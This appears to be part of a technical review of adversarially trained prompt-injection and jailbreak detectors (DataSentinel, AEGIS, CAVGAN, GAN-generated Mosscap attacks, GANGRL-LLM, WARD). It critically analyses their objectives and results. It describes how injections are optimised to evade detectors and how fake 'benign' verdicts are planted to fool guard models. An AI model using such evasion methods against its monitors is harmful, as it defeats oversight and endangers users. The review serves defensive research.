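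The weakness does no damage because the detection model has no tools and the detector uses its reply only to check for the key. An injection that diverts the main model of an email assistant may make the assistant send somebody's invoices to a stranger, while one that diverts the detection model only triggers an alarm.

Earlier work had given some evidence that vulnerability and usefulness go together. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and attack success across ten models. It suggested that this was because larger models are better at following instructions, including injected ones. A developer who wanted an easily diverted detector could therefore have picked a very large model, but would have had to pay to run it on every input. Fine-tuning offers a way to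 make a smaller model vulnerable instead.

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of attacks would have the weakness of any fixed list, though. An attacker could also evade known-answer detection by finding a text that diverts the main model while the detection model still repeats the key. Liu and colleagues made the search for such texts part of the training.

### The objective

Write x for clean data and x_a for the same data with an injected text a added. The detection model g, with parameters φ, receives the detection instruction s and should output the key k. The main model f receives the application's instruction t, and the attacker wants it to output the response r. The loss ℓ is the negative log of the probability that a model gives to a particular output, so it is near zero when the output is almost certain. In simplified notation, without the weights on the terms, the game is

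$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(g_\phi(s \oplus x), k\big) + \max_a \Big\{ -\ell\big(g_\phi(s \oplus x_a), k\big) - \ell\big(f(t \oplus x_a), r\big) \Big\}\Big]$$

where ⊕ joins two texts together.

The first term penalises false alarms, as the benign term does in the adapted IRGAN objective. It is large when the detection model fails to repeat the key on harmless data.

The attack generator is optimised to increase the second term, and the detector is trained to decrease it. The term is large when the detection model outputs the key on attacked data, because the loss is then small and has a minus sign in front of it.

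The third term does the job of a validity check. It penalises the generator when the main model is unlikely to give the response the attacker wants. Three made-up candidates show the effect:

| Injected text | Probability that the detector repeats the key | Probability that the main model obeys | Evasion loss | Diversion loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sentence | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 6.91 | 6.92 |
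| Blunt order | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.91 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Optimised text | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

The generator minimises the total, so it selects the third text, which is also the most useful one for training the detector. The harmless sentence evades detection almost perfectly but has the highest total. The penalty is softer than a strict validity constraint, because a text that diverts the main model only some of the time can still get a low total if it evades the detector very well.

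The third term doesn't contain the detector's parameters, so it can be dropped when optimising the detector, and the first can be dropped when optimising the injected text, which it doesn't contain. The detector moves first, as in the adapted IRGAN objective.

### Three rounds of search and fine-tuning

Training alternates between the generator and the detector for three rounds. In each round, the generator first takes 10 steps to improve the injected texts while the detector stays fixed. The detector then takes 500 fine-tuning steps on clean and attacked data while the texts stay fixed. In total, the detector gets 1,500 updates, and each attack gets at most 30 steps of search.

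The generator is a search over tokens. It uses an ordinary gradient, rather than the policy gradient of SeqGAN and IRGAN, to estimate roughly which replacement tokens might lower the loss, then tries some of them and measures the loss directly. Computing the gradient requires access to both models' internals, so if the application runs on a closed model, the developer has to substitute an open one during training.

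For IRGAN, Wang and colleagues trained a generator that retained what it learned from one query to the next. DataSentinel's search has no parameters for retaining information, and training produces only one model, the detector.

That removes several problems that spoiled earlier text games. The generator can't deteriorate during training as IRGAN's did on question answering, it needs no pre-training, and it doesn't depend on a single noisy reward to identify which of many words was responsible. But a search that swaps tokens has to start from an injected task that somebody supplied, so the variety of the attacks depends largely on the developer's choice of tasks and data. A few steps of token swapping won't rewrite an injection as a calendar entry or a customer complaint, which a language model could do.

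Ten steps is also a short search. Liu and colleagues use 10 by default, but in discussing an ablation that varies this number, they recommend more than 100. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) allowed 100 iterations when optimising attacks against a different detector. Mądry and colleagues' warning about training against weak attacks therefore applies, and testing the finished detector with attacks optimised against it is much more informative than the training loss.

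### A loss with no lower bound

Unlike IRGAN's objective, the contested term has no limit on how far the detector can improve it. Let P be the probability that the detection model outputs the key on an attacked input, treating the key as a single token for simplicity. The loss is −log P, and the detector's objective includes it with a minus sign, so the detector minimises log P. As P approaches zero, log P goes to minus infinity, so the detector can always lower the objective by making P smaller.

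A GAN's discriminator minimises −log(1 − P) on generated samples, where P is its estimate that the sample is real. That loss can't fall below zero. The two losses also have different slopes, given below with respect to the model's raw score, before conversion into a probability, for the key or, in the GAN's case, for "real".

| P | GAN loss, −log(1 − P) | Slope | DataSentinel's term, log P | Slope |
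|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.9999 |

In the GAN, the pressure to change the parameters weakens as the discriminator gets a sample right, whereas in DataSentinel it gets stronger. At P = 0.0001 the detector already catches practically every such attack and has nothing useful left to gain, but the pressure is close to its maximum.

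The clean term counteracts this only up to a point. Suppose a detector repeats the key with probability 0.99 on clean data and 0.01 on attacked data. The two terms add up to 0.01 − 4.61 = −4.60. If further training lowers the probabilities to 0.05 on clean data and 0.0001 on attacked data, the total becomes 3.00 − 9.21 = −6.21. This is a better score, even though the detector would now raise a false alarm on 95% of clean inputs.

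Training doesn't have to involve that trade-off. Clean and attacked inputs differ, so a model may be able to lower one probability without changing the other. But the objective doesn't rule the trade-off out, so the number of training steps is part of the design. A developer who fine-tuned for longer, or with a higher learning rate, could end up with a lower loss and a worse detector. It is sensible to decide when to stop training by checking error rates on held-out data.

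The best evidence of how real the danger is comes from machine unlearning, where researchers try to make a language model forget particular texts. A common method has the same form as DataSentinel's outer problem. It lowers the loss on texts the model should keep and raises it, by gradient ascent, on texts it should forget.

Ascent without the balancing term quickly makes the model useless, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes as "catastrophic collapse". The paper shows that the model's outputs can diverge as fast as linearly in the number of steps. This is consistent with the slopes in the table, since a slope that doesn't shrink moves the score by a similar amount at each step.

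Adding the balancing term helps, but evidence on how much is mixed. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) proved in *Stable Forgetting* that if ascent drives the loss of a simple feedforward network to infinity, the last layer's weights or its gradients must also grow without limit. In their experiments on language models, the weights grew excessively even with the balancing term. They stabilised training by passing the weight updates through a bounded function such as a sine.

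Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, tested 14 unlearning methods on models of three sizes. One of them, GradDiff, combines ascent and descent as DataSentinel does. On the two smaller models, GradDiff stopped at about the same level of forgetting as the other methods, but on the largest, with 8 billion parameters, it went further and the model's general ability collapsed.

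Losing general ability is less of a problem for DataSentinel, because its detection model does not need to write essays or answer questions. It matters only if it affects whether the model repeats the key. That could still happen on clean inputs unlike those in training, because the clean term does not directly constrain the model's behaviour on them.

### Results

Liu and colleagues evaluated DataSentinel on seven target tasks against nine existing attacks. Its false positive rate was at most 0.01 on every task. Their tables show a false negative rate of at most 0.02 against the existing attacks, although the text mentions rates of up to 0.07.

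These figures are very good compared with those of earlier detectors, but with an FPR of 0.01, about half the alarms would be false if 1% of inputs were malicious. Rates rounded to two decimal places can't show whether a detector meets the 0.1% limit that Jacob and colleagues set. Because known-answer detection checks only whether the key is present, it has no threshold that an operator could raise to get fewer false alarms. An operator could use the probability of the key as a score, but that would be a different detector and would need its own tests.

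The harder test used adaptive attacks, optimised both to evade DataSentinel and to divert the main model. The false negative rate was still at most 0.06 on six of the seven target tasks, but it was 0.87 on sentiment analysis.

The exception arises because the attacker's task was also sentiment analysis. Suppose the application asks whether a film review is positive, and the attacker wants the answer "negative". The attacker can add text that makes the review look negative, without displacing the application's instruction. The main model then carries out its original task and gets the wrong answer. This is an ordinary adversarial example, like the altered images in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. Because the data contains no competing instruction, the detection model repeats the key.

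More rounds of training would probably not fix this, because known-answer detection looks for a change of task, and in this case there isn't one. The same case arises outside the benchmark. Job applicants who hide text in a résumé to influence a screening program want a different answer from the same task, as do spammers who want a message classified as legitimate. DataSentinel may still catch hidden text that contains an explicit order, but the optimisation shows that an attack can work without one.

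### How much the game contributes

Unlike plain known-answer detection, DataSentinel fine-tunes its detection model and uses optimised attacks to do so. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the inner search. Under adaptive attack, its false negative rate was between 0.16 and 0.43 on the six tasks where the full version stayed at or below 0.06. Taken at face value, these results mean that the inner search helps the detector catch at least ten more attacks in every hundred on those tasks.

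However, the version without the game also differed in its training data and number of training steps, and either difference could account for some of the gap. The step count is a particular concern because the loss has no lower bound, so extra steps keep lowering the probability of the key on attacked inputs whether or not the attacks have improved. A fair test would train both versions on the same clean data and injected tasks for 1,500 updates, with the token search switched off in one.

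The adaptive attacks also pursue the same two aims as the attacks used in training, which favours the version trained on them. The result still has value, since an attacker who knows the defence would pursue those aims too. But the advantage may be smaller against attackers who work differently, for instance by having a language model rewrite the injection.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the detector with a plain classifier, which labels an input as clean or contaminated without a secret key, and trained it against the same kind of optimised attack. Its false positive rate was between 0.30 and 0.72, compared with at most 0.01 for DataSentinel.

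So the game by itself does not produce a usable detector, and the known-answer design accounts for much of DataSentinel's low false positive rate. One plausible reason is that an instruction-following model, even before fine-tuning, tends to repeat the key on clean text and fail to repeat it on many attacks, whereas a classifier has to learn the distinction from labelled examples. The false positive rates don't show how well the classifier ranked inputs, because a different threshold might have suited it better.

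Fine-tuning may also blur the difference between the two designs. The objective only requires the detection model to leave the key out of its reply to an attack, whether or not it follows the injected instruction. A model could learn to do that by recognising how injections look and replying with anything else. It would then be working as a classifier, with a classifier's tendency to fail on unfamiliar text. Checking whether the detection model's replies to attacks still follow the injected instructions would help to tell the two apart.

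### Harmless instructions and long documents

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag data that contains a harmless instruction. Such instructions are common in ordinary data, such as an email asking its reader to reply by Friday or the steps of a recipe. The detection model receives the data without the user's request, so it cannot determine whether the user would want an instruction followed. Training it to lose the key more readily could make these false alarms more common, unless the clean training data includes plenty of harmless instructions.

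The seven tasks are a mild test of this problem because most of their inputs are short, such as single sentences and text messages. *AlignSentinel* (2026) later reported extremely high false positive rates for DataSentinel on direct prompt injection, where the input normally contains instructions. Zou and colleagues, three of whom had worked on DataSentinel, also found that it flagged every clean input in two sets of long documents.

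## 2025: Games played with written prompts, internal activations and small text generators

DataSentinel replaced IRGAN's trained generator with a search over tokens. Other projects in 2025 kept both a generator and a discriminator but built them differently. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses two written prompts and trains no network. *CAVGAN* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) trains two small networks on a language model's activations. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Rashid and colleagues, 2025) trains text GANs from the 2010s, SeqGAN and a successor, RelGAN, on prompt attacks. GANGRL-LLM, the system in *Learning from Few Samples* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), deals with attacks on databases instead of language models, but labelled attacks are scarce there too.

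| System | What training changes | What acts as the discriminator | What the generator learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | The wording of an attack prompt and a detection prompt | A language model following the detection prompt | Written criticism |
| CAVGAN | Two small networks | A classifier of activations | The discriminator's gradient |
| SeqGAN | Two small text networks | A classifier of real and generated attacks | A reward for each token |
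| RelGAN | Two small text networks | A classifier of real and generated attacks | An approximate gradient |
| GANGRL-LLM | A code-writing language model and a classifier | A classifier of benign, malicious and fake code | Real examples and the probability of "malicious" |

### AEGIS: rewriting prompts in turn

The test case for AEGIS is a course at National Taiwan University in which a language model graded students' essays. Some students added text to their essays that got them full marks.

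In AEGIS, the attack prompt is text placed before and after an essay. The detection prompt follows the essay and asks a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, whether the text contains an injection. In each of up to eight rounds, the system first rewrites the attack prompt to beat the best detection prompt so far, then rewrites the detection prompt to catch the best attack.

The system scores an attack on two measures, how often it escapes detection and how much it raises the grade. The second is

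$$\Delta S = \frac{S_{\text{attacked}} - S_{\text{benign}}}{S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{benign}}}$$

where the three values of S are the grade with the attack, the grade without it and the highest possible grade. Raising an essay from 8 to 9 out of 10 gives 0.5, because the attack has gained half of the marks available. Raising one from 1 to 2 gives only 0.11. By default the two measures have equal weight.

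The grade term works as a validity check. Before the first round, the generated attacks escaped a hand-written detection prompt 97% of the time but were nearly harmless, with a ΔS of 0.01. After eight rounds, they escaped the same prompt 100% of the time, with a ΔS of 1.00. The students' own attacks escaped it 74% of the time, with a ΔS of 0.98.

A detection prompt's score is the average of its true positive rate (TPR = 1 − FNR), the share of attacks it catches, and its true negative rate (TNR = 1 − FPR), the share of benign essays it passes.

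AEGIS improves a prompt with a "textual gradient", a written suggestion that takes the place of a numerical gradient. The system collects cases where the prompt did badly and describes the failure, for example that an attack had a success rate of only 0.1 against a particular defence. A language model reads the description and suggests a change, then rewrites the prompt in a separate request. The system scores the new version and keeps the best few prompts. It asks for suggestions on both measures, so the suggestions for a detection prompt address missed attacks and false alarms. A "gradient buffer" stores earlier suggestions and adds them to the next description, which helps the model avoid repeating a mistake.

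Liu, Hsu and colleagues trained on 50 benign essays written by GPT and tested on real student essays, of which 143 were malicious and 100 benign. The paper's two versions report different figures, and these come from the later one.

| Detector | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written detection prompt | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Perplexity | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| AEGIS after four rounds | 0.76 | 0.88 |
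| AEGIS after eight rounds | 0.84 | 0.89 |

AEGIS never saw the students' attacks during training, so the test used unfamiliar data, on which many trained detectors do badly. But the comparison with the hand-written prompt is unfair, because the malicious essays had all got past the course's own defence, and the hand-written prompt is a revision of that defence. Llama Guard is also a weak baseline, because its developers built it to screen conversations for harmful content, and a request for full marks is not harmful in that sense.

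A TNR of 0.89 is poor for a system that accuses students of cheating. Among 1,000 essays of which 20 contain injections, a detector with these rates would catch about 17 and wrongly flag about 108. The detection score weights both rates equally, so a prompt that catches more injections can score higher even if it wrongly flags more essays. The final AEGIS prompt scores 0.865 and the hand-written prompt 0.62. If the TNR carried 90% of the weight, the scores would be 0.885 and 0.908, putting the hand-written prompt ahead.

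The detector is a prompt written in English, so a developer can read what it learned. In one run, the first version asked whether the essay stayed on its topic. By the fourth round, the prompt listed subtle, conditional and positively framed suggestions about grading, and it told the model to report an injection whenever the intent was uncertain. That instruction probably accounts for some of the false alarms. Averaged over three runs, the TPR rose from 0.08 to 0.75 in the first two rounds, and the TNR fell from 0.99 to 0.88. Six more rounds raised the TPR to 0.84 and did not change the TNR.

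The ablations favour the two-player design. A detection prompt trained against a fixed set of attacks detected those attacks almost perfectly but had a lower TPR on new ones, although the paper shows the difference only as curves. Removing the gradient buffer worsened final performance by about 15–20%. The evidence for giving feedback on both TPR and TNR is contradictory. The text describes many false alarms when the detection prompt got feedback only on its TPR, but the caption of the TNR graph reports no obvious difference between the versions.

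How well the prompt works also depends on the model it is used with. Unchanged, the final prompt caught 98% of the malicious essays with Gemini-2.5-flash, 39% with the smaller Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 15% with GPT-4.1-nano. When Liu, Hsu and colleagues ran the whole procedure with flash-lite instead, it caught 89% after four rounds. GPT-4.1-nano reached only 34% that way, so some models may be too weak for the task.

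Nobody reports an adaptive attack on the finished detector. The final attacks were tested against the hand-written prompt rather than the final detection prompt, which was tested on the students' essays.

### CAVGAN: a game between activations

CAVGAN is a defence against jailbreaks. Earlier research had found that a simple classifier can usually separate a language model's activations on malicious questions from those on benign ones, and that a successful jailbreak moves a malicious question's activations into the benign region. CAVGAN's generator learns to imitate that movement. It takes the activations for a malicious question and produces a change meant to make them look benign, while the language model stays fixed.

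Write h for the activations and D(h) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that they come from a benign question. The discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}[\log D(h)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{malicious}}[\log(1 - D(h))] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{malicious}}[\log(1 - D(h + G(h)))]$$

where G(h) is the generator's change. The first two terms make it an ordinary classifier of benign and malicious questions. The third teaches it to recognise malicious questions in disguise.

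This differs from a GAN in a way that suits a detector. By the same calculation as for a GAN, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(h) = \frac{p_{\text{benign}}(h)}{p_{\text{benign}}(h) + p_{\text{malicious}}(h) + p_{\text{disguised}}(h)}$$

If the generator becomes perfect, disguised activations are distributed exactly like benign ones, and the discriminator gives both a score of 1/2. But it still scores undisguised malicious activations near 0 wherever benign ones don't occur, because the second term has kept the undisguised ones in training.

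CAVGAN's objective also counts every malicious question twice, once plain and once disguised, but every benign question only once. It has no weight like RADAR's λ to correct this imbalance, so its discriminator may flag questions too often.

Li and colleagues trained on 100 malicious questions from existing collections and 100 benign ones written by GPT-4. In use, the discriminator checks the activations for each incoming prompt. If it flags a prompt, the system resends that prompt to the language model with a warning that it hides something harmful and an instruction to refuse.

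They tested the defence on SafeEdit, a benchmark of varied jailbreak prompts, and on ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. RA-LLM, the stronger of the two rival defences, changes prompts at random to expose attacks.

| Model | Jailbreaks stopped, no defence | RA-LLM | CAVGAN | Benign requests answered, no defence | RA-LLM | CAVGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.12% | 78.60% | 91.12% | 98.00% | 85.80% | 91.40% |
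| Llama3.1-8B | 11.34% | 73.78% | 77.22% | 99.60% | 92.80% | 93.60% |
| Mistral-8B | 18.59% | 71.18% | 76.37% | 99.60% | 89.20% | 91.06% |

CAVGAN did better than RA-LLM on both measures for every model. Its average over the three models is 81.57%. The 84.17% in the paper's abstract is the average for Qwen and Llama alone.

These rates reflect the language model's behaviour as well as the discriminator's. The model may refuse a jailbreak that the discriminator missed, or answer one that it flagged. It may also answer a benign request despite the warning, so the discriminator could be raising more false alarms than the table suggests. Even so, the defence lost 6% to 9% of ordinary requests from Alpaca, which aren't designed to look suspicious.

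The training set contained malicious questions but no jailbreak prompts, so the results on SafeEdit could mean that the generator's disguises resemble real ones, or that a plain classifier of activations would have caught most of the same prompts. Testing a discriminator trained without the generator would have shown which explanation is true, but Li and colleagues did not do this. The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4's style in the benign questions, since every benign training example had it.

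The generator did best with about 100 training samples, and its success rate fell from 98% to 91% when the number rose to 150. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the simplicity of the networks and the fluctuations of GAN training.

### SeqGAN and RelGAN trained on prompt attacks

Rashid and colleagues wanted to know whether someone with cheap hardware could mass-produce prompt attacks. RelGAN, from 2019, connects distant words better than SeqGAN does and replaces SeqGAN's policy gradient with a continuous approximation called Gumbel-Softmax. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model on the same data.

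The data came from Mosscap, the set of password-extraction attempts that Fomin also used. Rashid and colleagues started with 278,945 messages and removed near-duplicates and messages that were very short or very long. That left 52,316 for training and 15,732 for testing. Each trained model then generated 5,000 new messages.

They tested 200 messages from each source on GPT-4o, which had been told to keep a password secret, and on the PromptGuard detector.

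| Source of the messages | Revealed something about the password | Flagged by PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| People (Mosscap test set) | More than 20% | 99.16% |
| Llama 3.2 | 18% | 93.75% |
| RelGAN | 9% | 99.19% |
| SeqGAN | Less than 5% | 99.57% |

The GANs generated weaker attacks than the small language model, and these were no harder for PromptGuard to detect than the originals. Rashid and colleagues suggest that GANs stay too close to their training messages. RelGAN did better in a separate test on Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. It came close to Llama overall and did best on one level, though the test used only 50 attempts per source.

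SeqGAN's messages were the most varied and RelGAN's the least, according to two measures of similarity between a model's outputs. SeqGAN's variety comes partly from incoherence, since GPT-4o also rated its messages the least grammatical and the hardest to understand.

Rashid and colleagues didn't train a detector on the generated messages, so it's unknown whether the messages would help. At the rates in the table, about 40 of RelGAN's 5,000 messages and 20 of SeqGAN's would get past PromptGuard, compared with about 300 of Llama's. A detector learns most from the attacks it misses, so Llama looks like a better source of training data than the two GANs. But nobody checked whether those 300 messages still work as attacks, and some may be harmless.

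The high detection rates are also weak evidence of PromptGuard's quality, because Rashid and colleagues left the study of false alarms for later work. PromptGuard did badly in PromptShield's benchmark, which strictly limited false alarms.

The discriminators from these GANs could not serve as detectors either, because they were trained to distinguish Mosscap's attacks from generated ones, without any benign prompts.

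Rashid and colleagues propose that defences check the language quality of incoming messages, as spam filters have long done with phishing emails. This would catch much of SeqGAN's output, but it would also penalise people who type carelessly or write in a second language, and it would miss fluently written attacks.

### GANGRL-LLM: a generator that helps the discriminator

In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a website form, hoping the database will run them. GANGRL-LLM trains a generator and a detector of such commands on about 1,000 labelled examples.

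Its discriminator sorts code into benign, malicious and fake. The fake class comes from a small network that turns random noise into imitations of the discriminator's internal representations of code. These two networks play an adversarial game, in the semi-supervised form that Dai and colleagues analysed. The attack generator, a code-writing language model with 1.5 billion parameters, takes no part in that game. Ma and colleagues train it to minimise

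$$-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{real}} \mid x) - \lambda \log r(y_{\text{gen}})$$

where x is a description of an attack, y_real is a real attack that fits it, y_gen is the generator's own attempt and r is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the attempt is malicious. The weight λ shrinks during training.

The generator is therefore rewarded when the discriminator recognises its output, so the two players cooperate. If the generator can write two working attacks, and the discriminator gives one a 95% probability of being malicious and the other 40%, IRGAN would reward the second more because it is more deceptive, but GANGRL-LLM rewards the first more. The training signal for correcting the discriminator's score is 1 minus the probability, or 0.05 for the first attack and 0.60 for the second, so the second would give a signal twelve times as strong. However, cooperation discourages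 the generator from writing harmless code that keeps a malicious label.

As printed, the second term could not train the generator. The reward depends on the generator's parameters only through sampled text, which blocks the gradient, and the formula lacks the log-probability factor of a policy gradient. The code may differ from the formula, since the generator's scores fell when Ma and colleagues removed the discriminator. They also tried an ordinary policy gradient with the discriminator's score as the only reward. The generator then scored 6.56 out of 10 for quality, as judged by another language model, compared with 7.02 after plain fine-tuning. One of its outputs repeated the same function call dozens of times.

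Unlike Rashid and colleagues, Ma and colleagues tested the generated attacks as training data. They trained a BERT classifier, a small pre-trained language model, on 600 samples, then replaced some of them or added more. The counts below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

| Training data | Attacks caught, of 300 | Benign inputs flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 original samples | 300 | 100 |
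| 200 of the 600 replaced with generated ones | 300 | 54 |
| 200 generated samples added | 299 | 30 |
| 300 generated samples added | 300 | 17 |

The original classifier flagged everything, so it had learned nothing useful. The generated samples clearly helped, and the second row shows that this wasn't only because they added more data. An FPR of 17% is still far too high for most websites. The experiment also didn't test samples from a generator that had only ordinary fine-tuning, so the discriminator's reward may have contributed nothing to the gain.

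When Ma and colleagues added 1,000 generated attacks to the training data of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, it started to flag every input. Its accuracy rose from 48.9% to 80% only because attacks made up 80% of the test set. Before the change, it had missed 64% of the attacks but raised no false alarms.

An existing commercial detector caught 997 of 1,000 attacks from the trained generator. Ma and colleagues take this as proof that the attacks are valid. The result also means that the detector would learn almost nothing new from training on them.

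### Gains and losses against IRGAN's generator

IRGAN's generator learned from a single noisy number for each document it picked. A textual gradient carries more information per example because it can include the phrase that revealed an attack. AEGIS needed only 40 essays for training and 10 for validation. Textual gradients also work with closed models because they require only the models' replies. However, each revision takes several calls to a language model, and in each round the detection prompt trains against only the single best attack. IRGAN's temperature setting was meant to prevent this kind of concentration. Advice from earlier rounds can survive in the wording of the detection prompt, but later revisions may drop it.

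CAVGAN also removes the noise, by working on activations. These are continuous, so the discriminator's gradient reaches the generator directly, as in an image GAN. Like IRGAN's generator and unlike DataSentinel's search, CAVGAN's generator keeps what it has learned and can disguise a new question immediately. But IRGAN's negatives were all real documents, whereas CAVGAN's altered activations may not correspond to any prompt a person could write. The discriminator could spend its training on disguises that no attacker can produce and miss some that attackers can. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so only the provider of a closed model can use it on that model.

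SeqGAN and RelGAN can write attacks that aren't in any collection, which IRGAN's selector could not do. However, they are rewarded for resembling known attacks, so their training does little to steer them toward attacks that a detector misses. Using a prompt detector's score as a reward would change that, but they would then need a validity check, and most of their fluency would still have to come from pre-training.

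## 2026: Guard models trained against language-model attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90% of the time. A new guard model therefore needed to withstand an attacker who adapts to it. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model against such an attacker.

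WARD protects web agents, which browse sites on a user's behalf. At each step, it reads the user's request, the page's HTML and a screenshot, and decides whether the page contains a prompt injection. DataSentinel's detection model, by contrast, has no access to the user's request. WARD runs alongside the agent and comes in two sizes, 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters.

### Two rounds of supervised training

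Training starts with 177,585 labelled samples, about half of them malicious. Cao and colleagues had an agent record pages from 709 real web addresses, then added attacks to them as pop-ups, banners, chat boxes and similar elements. They also built imitations of ten platforms, such as email and social media sites, and put attacks in the messages, posts and comments.

Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote both the malicious and the harmless insertions, for the same kinds of places on the same pages. A guard trained on both therefore gains little from recognising Gemini's style. That shortcut spoiled the written negatives in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*. For each page, the guard learns to output a short explanation, the attacker's goal, the location of the injection (HTML, screenshot, both or none) and the label.

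The second round trains the guard to resist attacks on itself. WARD reads the same page as the agent, so an attacker can add text claiming that a security check has already found the page benign. Cao and colleagues added such claims to 10,500 malicious samples and mixed in 10,500 benign ones. They then tested the guard with fake verdicts written in its own output format, which were not in its training data. Without the second round, the larger model's recall (the share of attacks caught) fell as low as 17% on one benchmark. With it, both models caught every attack on all five benchmarks.

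### The co-evolution stage

The third stage uses 49 more web addresses and four more imitation platforms, and runs for three cycles. The attack generator, again Gemini-3-Flash, receives a page, the user's task, an attack goal and a place to put its text. It writes an injection, and if a validator accepts it, the guard examines the page. An attack that the guard misses is saved as a success. Otherwise the generator revises its text, making up to five attempts per sample. It stops attacking a site after ten successes, so a cycle can collect at most 530 attacks, very few compared with the supervised data.

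The validator is the same Gemini model with different instructions. It checks that the injection serves the attack goal and appears where it should, and rates from 1 to 4 how likely an agent is to follow it. It does not run the attack on a real agent, so some attacks in the collection may not work. Because Gemini both writes and judges the attacks, it may also overlook the same problems in both roles.

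The generator's weights are fixed, so it can't deteriorate as IRGAN's did. It adapts through a memory that the system adds to its prompt. One part of the memory holds earlier attempts on the same sample, with the guard's verdicts and the validator's comments. Another holds what succeeded and failed elsewhere on the same site. Kinds of attack that Gemini-3-Flash doesn't produce never reach the guard, and nothing in the memory transfers from one site to another.

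WARD's third stage uses a policy gradient to train the guard, whereas IRGAN used one for the generator. The guard earns a reward of 1 for the right label and the right location, 0.5 for the right label with the wrong location, and 0 for the wrong label. The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The guard writes six answers for each page, and the usual form of GRPO gives answer i the weight

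$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_6)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_6)}$$

where R_i is its reward. Training raises the probability of answers with positive weights and lowers that of the others.

Suppose an attack is in the HTML and the model gives six answers. Two identify it correctly, one detects it but places it in the screenshot, which earns half the reward, and three call the page benign. The mean reward is 0.42, and the weights are +1.30 for each correct answer, +0.19 for the one with the wrong location and −0.93 for each "benign". If the other five answers had all been correct, the one with the wrong location would have scored below average, and training would have discouraged it. The half reward therefore trains the model to get the label right first and the location later.

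The group's mean reward gives each page its own baseline, which IRGAN's implementation lacked. But if the guard labels a malicious page benign in all six answers, every reward is 0 and the guard learns nothing from that page. This may happen fairly often because WARD collects the attacks its guard has just missed, but Cao and colleagues don't report the frequency.

The paper's formula for the guard's update includes only the successful attacks, but its appendix describes adding benign samples from each site in proportion to the malicious ones, so the update does have a benign term. The appendix doesn't give the ratio, which corresponds to λ in the adapted IRGAN objective.

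### Detection and false alarms

Cao and colleagues compared WARD with 25 other models on pages from sites outside its training data and on four existing benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, VPI, shares five authors with WARD. WebAgentGuard is an earlier guard for web agents.

| Share of attacks caught | WARD-0.8B | WARD-2B | Gemini-3-Flash | WebAgentGuard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD's own test set | 99.60% | 99.67% | 96.53% | 85.20% |
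| Popup | 100% | 100% | 99.78% | 76.14% |
| EIA | 100% | 100% | 99.93% | 84.72% |
| VPI | 100% | 100% | 93.14% | 78.10% |
| WASP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.33% |

Both versions of WARD did at least as well as the much larger model that wrote their training data. The EIA, VPI and WASP tests contain only malicious samples, so perfect recall on them does not rule out frequent false alarms, and WASP has only 84 samples. On WARD's own test set of 1,500 benign pages, the published precision and recall imply 14 false alarms for the smaller version (a false-positive rate of 0.9%) and 19 for the larger (1.3%).

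WARD's false-positive rate was lower in ordinary browsing. Cao and colleagues ran WARD beside an agent on 802 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and assumed that every page was benign. Over 7,605 steps, the rate was 0.26% for the smaller version and 0.25% for the larger. WebAgentGuard's two versions flagged 7.2% and 13.1% of steps. WARD's false alarms made the agent fail two or three more tasks. That is fewer than the number of flagged steps, perhaps because some flags fell on the same task or on tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

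WARD's false positive rate of 0.25% is very good for a detector that catches nearly every attack, but it exceeds the 0.1% limit in PromptShield. If one page in a thousand contained an attack and WARD caught them all, about 29% of its alarms would be correct.

### What co-evolution adds to supervised training

The appendix also compares each version of WARD before and after the third stage. For the adaptive test, the generator attacked pages from unfamiliar sites and had ten attempts per sample, twice as many as in training.

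| Version | Attacks caught, own test set | Attacks caught, VPI | Samples where an attack got through in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, supervised only | 99.33% | 99.35% | 28.75% |
| 0.8B, with co-evolution | 99.60% | 100% | 5.62% |
| 2B, supervised only | 99.47% | 99.67% | 21.88% |
| 2B, with co-evolution | 99.67% | 100% | 3.12% |

Supervised training accounts for almost all of WARD's performance on fixed attacks. Co-evolution made a large difference only when the attacker could adapt. The percentages are consistent with a test of 160 samples, in which the smaller guard's failures would have fallen from 46 to 9 and the larger guard's from 35 to 5. Both guards clearly improved, but the gap between their final versions is too small to show that either is better.

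Almost no attacks got past the final guards within five attempts, the number used in training. Failures appeared at ten attempts, which suggests that an attacker who kept trying would find more. Cao and colleagues have released the models, so an attacker can test as many attacks as they like in private before putting one on a real page.

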